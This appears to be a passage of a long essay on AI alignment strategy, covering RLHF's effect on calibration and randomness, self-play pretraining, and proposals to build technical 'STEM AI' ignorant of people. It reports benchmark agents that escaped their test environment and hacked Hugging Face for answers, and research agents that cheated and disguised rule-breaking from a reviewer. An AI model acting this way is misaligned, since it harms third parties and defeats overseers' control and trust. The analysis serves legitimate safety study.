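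A model can also lose calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Suppose a base model can't tell apart the questions in a set where answer A is right 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and it gives the two answers in those proportions. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, A's average reward is 0.2 higher than B's. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best RLHF policy multiplies the odds in favour of A by e², or about 7.4, so the model then gives A 92 percent of the time. Its accuracy rises from 52 to 58 percent, but the probability it gives A is now far above the 60 percent chance that A is correct.

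In this example the reward comes from correctness, so a verifier would have the same effect as a perfect rater. Human raters can make this effect worse if they prefer confident answers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training but much less closely afterwards.

The same arithmetic applies to tasks that need variety. If someone asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, no single answer is better than another, and a rater who sees one number at a time can't reward randomness. But if raters score 7 only 0.2 higher than the other numbers, the best policy picks 7 42 percent of the time, up from 9 percent.

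West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found much the same pattern when they compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions. The base model already chose seven most often, and tuning exaggerated this. By a standard statistical measure, the tuned models' choices were roughly ten times or more further from an even spread than the base model's.

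When asked for ten random numbers, the tuned models most often repeated none, although a truly random sequence has no repeats only about once in 650 tries. The base model most often produced three repeats, as a random process does.

They also had the models play against a program that had access to the probability of each move the model might make. In rock paper scissors, the program played the move that beats the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the versions with 70 billion parameters.

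| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Trained on example answers only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Full Tulu 3 training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The version trained only on example answers had lost much of its unpredictability before anyone optimised it for preferences. So human ratings explain only part of the loss, and the experiment can't separate their effect from the effects of the other steps. A model that can run programs can call a random number generator, which solves the problem for lotteries but not for writing.

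West and Potts held 12 small poetry contests in which people compared poems by the base model and two tuned models. The base model won all four contests for originality, none of the four for pleasantness, and one of the four for overall preference. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Each contest had only 15 poems, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it fits the other results, since training a model to write what most raters prefer does little to encourage unusual writing.

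### Training without human text

None of these models shows what happens when a language model has no human text to learn from. Descriptions such as "zero data" can mislead. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* that most recent work in which language models set their own problems begins with a pretrained model. Training on another language model's text doesn't remove the human influence either, because that text passes on much of what the other model learned from people.

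Most systems trained without human text have been narrow. AlphaZero learned board games from their rules, and AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from biological data. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated world that generated new landscapes and games automatically. The agents could play simple games they hadn't seen before, including hide and seek, but only inside that world.

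Cowsik and colleagues tried to train something closer to a language model. They started with two small networks with random settings, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner tries to predict each byte of the programs' output. Bytes can encode text, images or sound, so the same learner can try to predict all three.

The generator needs a reward for programs that teach the learner something. Cowsik and colleagues compare the change that a program's output would make to the learner with the learner's recent changes. The reward is high when the output would change the learner a lot in the same direction. Material the learner has already learned would change it very little, and random bytes would push it in no consistent direction, so neither gets a high reward. Rewarding programs for being hard to predict would fail,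 because the generator could add random bytes.

The generator soon found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for powers of three. The learner got steadily better at predicting web text, photographs, speech, melodies and computer code, although it had trained on none of them. For web text, the part of its error that more computation could remove shrank in proportion to C^(−0.123), where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of that error. The learner could also work out from examples in its input how to reverse a string, look up a paired item or add two numbers.

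It can't learn facts this way. Cowsik and colleagues explain this with a formula for the learner's error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, D_u is how much it has learned about patterns that occur in many kinds of data, D_c is how much it has learned about the particular world that produced the data, and C is a constant. Self-play increases D_u, so the last term shrinks. But it doesn't change D_c, so the term B/D_c^β remains however long training lasts. For example, a model can't learn the boiling point of ethanol, or what the word "ethanol" means, from running random programs.

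Even here, a little information about people got in, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate partly by testing how well the learner predicted web text. This is far too little to give the learner a useful model of humans, but it shows how hard it is to keep such information out completely.

Developers are more likely to use such data alongside human text than in place of it. A learner that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of recorded sound to finish its later training, while one that started from scratch needed 496 million, though their final error rates were close. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a small amount of program-generated data improved later learning from ordinary text and code. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to chemistry, where labelled data is scarce.

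Developers could also filter human text to remove what it reveals about people. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that removed documents likely to lead to harmful phrases. The resulting models wrote less harmful text and were slightly worse at predicting language. Removing information about people would be much harder because, as Christiano expected, almost anything people make reveals something about them, even a chemistry textbook. The OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's data show how easily unintended material gets through.

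Nobody has reported training a frontier-scale language model without human text, so any estimate of how much capability such a model would lose has to be inferred from small experiments. Cowsik and colleagues' models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and DeepSeek's base model is about 27,000 times as large. Their formula suggests that a larger model would still lack facts, but D_c includes facts about molecules as well as people. A developer could supply measurements, simulations and formal proofs and leave out ordinary writing. Nobody has measured how well a large model trained that way would reason. People would have to give it problems in a formal language because it wouldn't understand English.

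## Building technical systems first and postponing value alignment

Some alignment researchers have suggested that developers first build powerful AI for science and engineering, keeping it as ignorant of people as they can. A system that couldn't read English might still design a better battery or predict how a drug binds to its target. Developers would use what it invented and leave getting an AI system to understand and pursue human values until later, when they might have better tools or more time.

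### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an early version of this approach in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks on command. The designers of a behaviorist genie stop it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. The name recalls behaviourism, the school of psychology that described what people do without theorising about their minds.

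The restriction on modelling minds applies to the genie's programmers, other AI systems and even distant civilisations. A genie under this restriction would be bad at manipulating its programmers and less likely to simulate people in enough detail that the simulations could suffer. It would still need most other safety measures, including corrigibility. But according to Arbital, it could understand materials and machines well enough for "game-changing achievements". However, its designers would lose several obvious ways of teaching it what people mean, even by limited commands.

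Enforcing the restriction would be hard. One design includes a system that detects when a modelling problem is becoming a problem about minds and sends it to an approved model. The system would also have to detect models of things that people only partly affect, such as a forecast of electricity demand. Another design uses a fixed, well-understood algorithm and requires human monitors to approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. The monitors could not keep up if the AI proposed a new subject involving people every second.

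In a comment below the Arbital article, a reader raises the more basic objection that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, its design is deeply flawed and will probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely only on keeping the AI ignorant of people. The objection is weaker against a designer who has tried to make the AI safe, isn't sure of having succeeded, and wants to limit the damage from a mistake.

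### Garrabrant's three claims

In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant divided the case for this approach into three claims: that developers can build an AI that is extremely capable in a field such as physics but does hardly any human modelling, that such an AI is safer than one that models people, and that it is enough to get the world safely past the dangers of advanced AI.

Garrabrant gave the safety claim a moderate probability and the last one a small but not negligible probability. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about all three. Small differences matter because the probabilities multiply. If each claim has a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. At 40 percent each, it is 6.4 percent, about half as much. Their main disagreement was about the alternative. Shah thought overseeing systems that do model people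 was more than a hundred times as likely to work, while Garrabrant was dissatisfied with every option and wanted researchers to explore several.

Garrabrant gave an example of how people might use the technology, in a plan he called silly. They would turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves that iterated amplification tries to approximate. Training a model to approximate HCH may go wrong, but with accurate scans and enough computing power, nobody would need the approximation. Advances in physics and engineering would then have removed an alignment problem. Another participant in the discussion warned that ideas might spread through a very large HCH because they were catchy rather than true.

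Garrabrant also had a rough idea of how to train the AI. It could practise on problems that a computer could solve by brute force given unlimited time, such as differential equations, so that a program could check its answers. He didn't know how to get from there to a reliable brain scanner, or whether an AI could solve such hard problems without learning to reason about agents in general. He and Shah both thought a system of this kind should avoid reasoning about any agents, not only humans, because an AI that understood agents might plan against whoever was running it even without knowing that they were human.

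### STEM AI on four criteria

In 2020, Hubinger gave the plan its most systematic assessment, judging it by the same four criteria as ten other proposals. Under the plan, which he called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems. They would use transparency tools to check that the model's internal representations didn't cover anything else.

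| Criterion | Question | Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like a system that fully pursued its training objective? | Probably not |
| Inner alignment | Does training produce a system that pursues this objective and not some other goal? | Unclear, but perhaps easier without human models |
| Training competitiveness | Could a leading developer afford to train it without losing its lead? | Depends on how hard technical subjects are to learn |
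| Performance competitiveness | Could it do what people want advanced AI to do? | Possibly huge economic benefits, but no alignment research |

The pessimistic answer on outer alignment rests on the fact that more computers and energy help with almost any technical problem, even solving equations. A sufficiently capable system that cared only about solving such problems would have a reason to take resources that people need. Hubinger thought STEM AI could still be safe if training never produced a system that planned in this way.

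He saw two ways to try to ensure this. Developers could prevent the model from running any goal-directed search of its own, or they could make it myopic, so that it judges each answer by a fixed standard and ignores what happens afterwards. He thought both might be easier without human models, because a system that models agents may be more likely to become an agent itself. However, a model that stays within its subject can still build a program that goes outside it. If asked for a new catalyst, the model might write a second program to search for one, and developers would have to check which subjects that program's reasoning covered as well.

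In 2020, nobody knew how hard it would be to train a general scientific reasoner compared with a language model. Shah predicted in 2021 that learning from people how to reason would be much easier than discovering it from scratch through something like evolution. The evidence since then mostly supports him. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from right answers alone, but only because it had already been trained on enough human text to solve some of the problems. The self-play models that started without human text are still tiny.

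### AlphaFold and the systems that came after it

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a good example of what a technical system can do without knowing about people. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, partly by comparing the sequence with related ones from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together across species are often close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold learned to make its predictions from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured.

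DeepMind has published over 200 million structures predicted by AlphaFold, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The training data contains some information about people, because biologists measure the proteins that interest them, which are often the ones that matter in medicine, but this information would be useless for manipulating anybody. Biologists can also test AlphaFold's output in the laboratory, so they don't have to assume its predictions are correct.

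Shah accepted AlphaFold as proof that a system can exceed people at some technical work without modelling them, but he would still have bet against training such a system to do good scientific reasoning in general. People choose which disease to study, propose the hypothesis and plan the experiment when they use AlphaFold. Systems that have begun to take over that work include the unreleased OpenAI model behind the 722 mathematical manuscripts and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on AI research. Unlike AlphaFold, these are language models, which learn from human writing. So the leading general systems for science are far from free of human models, even when a program checks their answers.

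An incident in July 2026 showed why this matters for a system with a purely technical task. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents exploit software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had concluded that it might have the benchmark's answers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

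The agents could guess that Hugging Face might have the answers only because they knew what people publish and where. A system that had learned nothing about people couldn't have made that guess, but it might still have escaped, because finding a software flaw is a technical problem and STEM AI would be good at those. Ignorance of people limits what a system can do after it escapes its test environment more than it helps prevent the escape.

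### The alignment help this route gives up

Hubinger objected that STEM AI, unlike every other proposal he reviewed, can't do alignment research. Its safety comes from not modeling people, and alignment research is largely about what people want from AI. AI systems didn't yet do this research in 2020, but they now do some of it, so we can say more about what developers would give up.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model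 for about half an hour on one chip and send it to a separate program to test. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that achieves 80 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent.

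The agents improved the models on all ten failures. On deception, according to Anthropic, their best methods averaged 85 percent of the possible improvement, while methods that human researchers proposed averaged 20 percent. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the people submitted their ideas once and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

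In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it brought the model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65 percent. The released version, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent. The audit covers only those failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall. Still, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, which is a kind of help that STEM AI couldn't give.

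A system without models of humans could have done part of this work, since the testing program returned a number that any optimiser can try to raise. It couldn't have read the earlier research or written examples of answers that resist flattery. Reading the research seems to have mattered. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from the work on sycophancy, the agents' score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though the researchers ran each version only once.

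There is less evidence that AI systems can help where nobody has a benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents with a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that create benchmarks, found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. These findings are compatible because Chen's agents had benchmarks to aim at, while the agents in the second study had to decide what was worth measuring.

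Alignment research also has to determine whether the next system is safe to use, which no benchmark settles. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI-written research could make people confident in a wrong answer even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safe systems always pass a test, and unsafe ones pass it 20 percent of the time. If the system passes five independent tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.03 percent. If all five tests have the same blind spot, so that an unsafe system that passes one passes them all, the chance falls only to about 17 percent. Someone has to judge which case is closer to the truth, and AI agents that share training data and methods are likely to share blind spots too.

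*Alignment is not solved* suggests that agents could try many ideas, even without good judgment about which are promising, and then repeat the experiments with the most interesting results many times. This would remove results due to luck, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken assumption about what an experiment measures.

Some of the agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues collected. In most of these, the agent just retested the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating. Still, misleading a reviewer takes some understanding of the reviewer, so the knowledge that makes these agents useful for alignment research also gives them a way to corrupt that research.

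Hubinger's objection is therefore stronger than in 2020 for failures people can already measure, and remains uncertain for the rest. Developers could avoid the loss by using ordinary language models for alignment research and keeping only their most powerful systems away from human modelling. Shah favoured a mild version of this, steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

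### Technology that helps everyone build AI

STEM AI could also make the later problem harder. Hubinger worried that its inventions would make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. Better chips, for example, would let anyone who buys them train a larger model.

New technology can speed up both alignment research and the development of dangerous systems, and the outcome depends on which it helps more. Suppose alignment researchers need ten more years, and less careful developers need twelve to build a dangerous system. If an AI designs a chip that lets the developers work 1.5 times as fast, they need only eight years and the researchers finish too late, although the AI did nothing wrong. If the chip also speeds up alignment research by the same factor, the researchers finish in under seven years, which is in time. Hubinger suggested concentrating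 on technology that might help with alignment, such as simulating a whole human brain, but he wasn't sure that this was possible or would help.

Purely technical results can also create dangers unrelated to training AI. Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so an AI that found a fast way to solve them could expose private data even if it had no concept of privacy. Governments have already had to consider this risk. In December 2026, the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies relating to cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

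### Safe for how long

Shah thought STEM AI might be the safer choice for a system somewhat more intelligent than people. Such a system would find it hard to behave well until the right moment and then turn on its overseers, because that would require predicting their reactions. He was much more afraid of STEM AI at far higher intelligence. A system with goals might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. A very intelligent system might learn quickly enough to act before its overseers noticed. With amplification, by contrast, he could at least hope that training had produced a system that was really trying to help.

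Garrabrant largely accepted this. He didn't want anyone to rely on STEM AI forever, and he agreed that it postpones the problem, since human values have to shape the future at some point. He replied that one approach risks producing reasoning that nobody can follow, while the other risks manipulation. Because he couldn't say which risk was greater, he wanted researchers to work on reducing both, and he thought they had neglected ways to avoid human models much more than ways to improve human oversight. Shah became slightly more interested in the idea but still wouldn't have put resources into it.

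### Whether developers would hold back

Shah's remaining objection was that developers would accept a less useful system only under strong global coordination or if one of them was far ahead. Even being far ahead might not be enough. A developer that wanted to use STEM AI to stop others from building dangerous systems would need a plan that accounted for how governments, companies and voters would respond, which the AI couldn't predict. People would have to make the plan, and the AI could contribute only specific technologies.

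Events in 2026 give some evidence about coordination. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause. Signatory Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports. Another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

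On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. US antitrust law may be another obstacle. Holland & Knight warns that it could treat an agreement between competitors to slow innovation as illegal, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

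The companies later signed an accord on safety controls with the Trump administration. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. These measures may make AI development safer, but they don't limit its speed.

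Anthropic's decision to delay training is a small exception to Gao's claim that nobody will stop alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, although smaller research projects would continue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted time to strengthen the model's safeguards and bring it closer to human values. He also called for federal legislation, arguing that voluntary measures weren't enough.

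However, this is not the restraint Shah had in mind. Anthropic is using the time to align a model that knows a great deal about people, rather than to build one that doesn't. A company that gave up human models would have to give up chatbots and most of the other products people pay it for. Anthropic would have had to explain such a decision to the investors who bought $81.3 billion of its shares 11 days before Amodei's announcement. The events of 2026 show that developers will accept some delay, but they give little reason to expect the much larger sacrifice this plan requires.

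### What a successful deferral would need

Shah's argument implies that the system gets more dangerous as it improves, so developers would have to decide in advance how capable to let it become. In their statement after Amodei's, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News. STEM AI, which they weren't proposing, would need a similar limit and a test that shows when the system has begun to learn about people.

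Garrabrant thought such a test might resemble a measurement of mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Ordinary mutual information wouldn't work, because a system that understands physics shares information with every physicist. The test would have to ignore what the system and people both know about the world and detect only what the system knows about people. Garrabrant thought nobody had yet invented the right concept.

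The technology would also need a use that makes the later problem easier. Cures for diseases and cheap energy would be very valuable, but they wouldn't help anyone align a more general system. Brain simulation might help, by letting researchers work much faster or by making HCH possible. But a simulated person is the most detailed human model possible, and somebody would have to decide whom to simulate and whether those people could be trusted with so much power.

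Finally, somebody would have to develop a method for aligning systems that do model humans, without help from STEM AI. Developers therefore couldn't restrict every system, because researchers can't learn much about how a system uses its knowledge of people if no system has any. They would need to keep some systems that model humans, probably less capable ones, and then find out whether a method that works on those still works on a system as powerful as the STEM AI.
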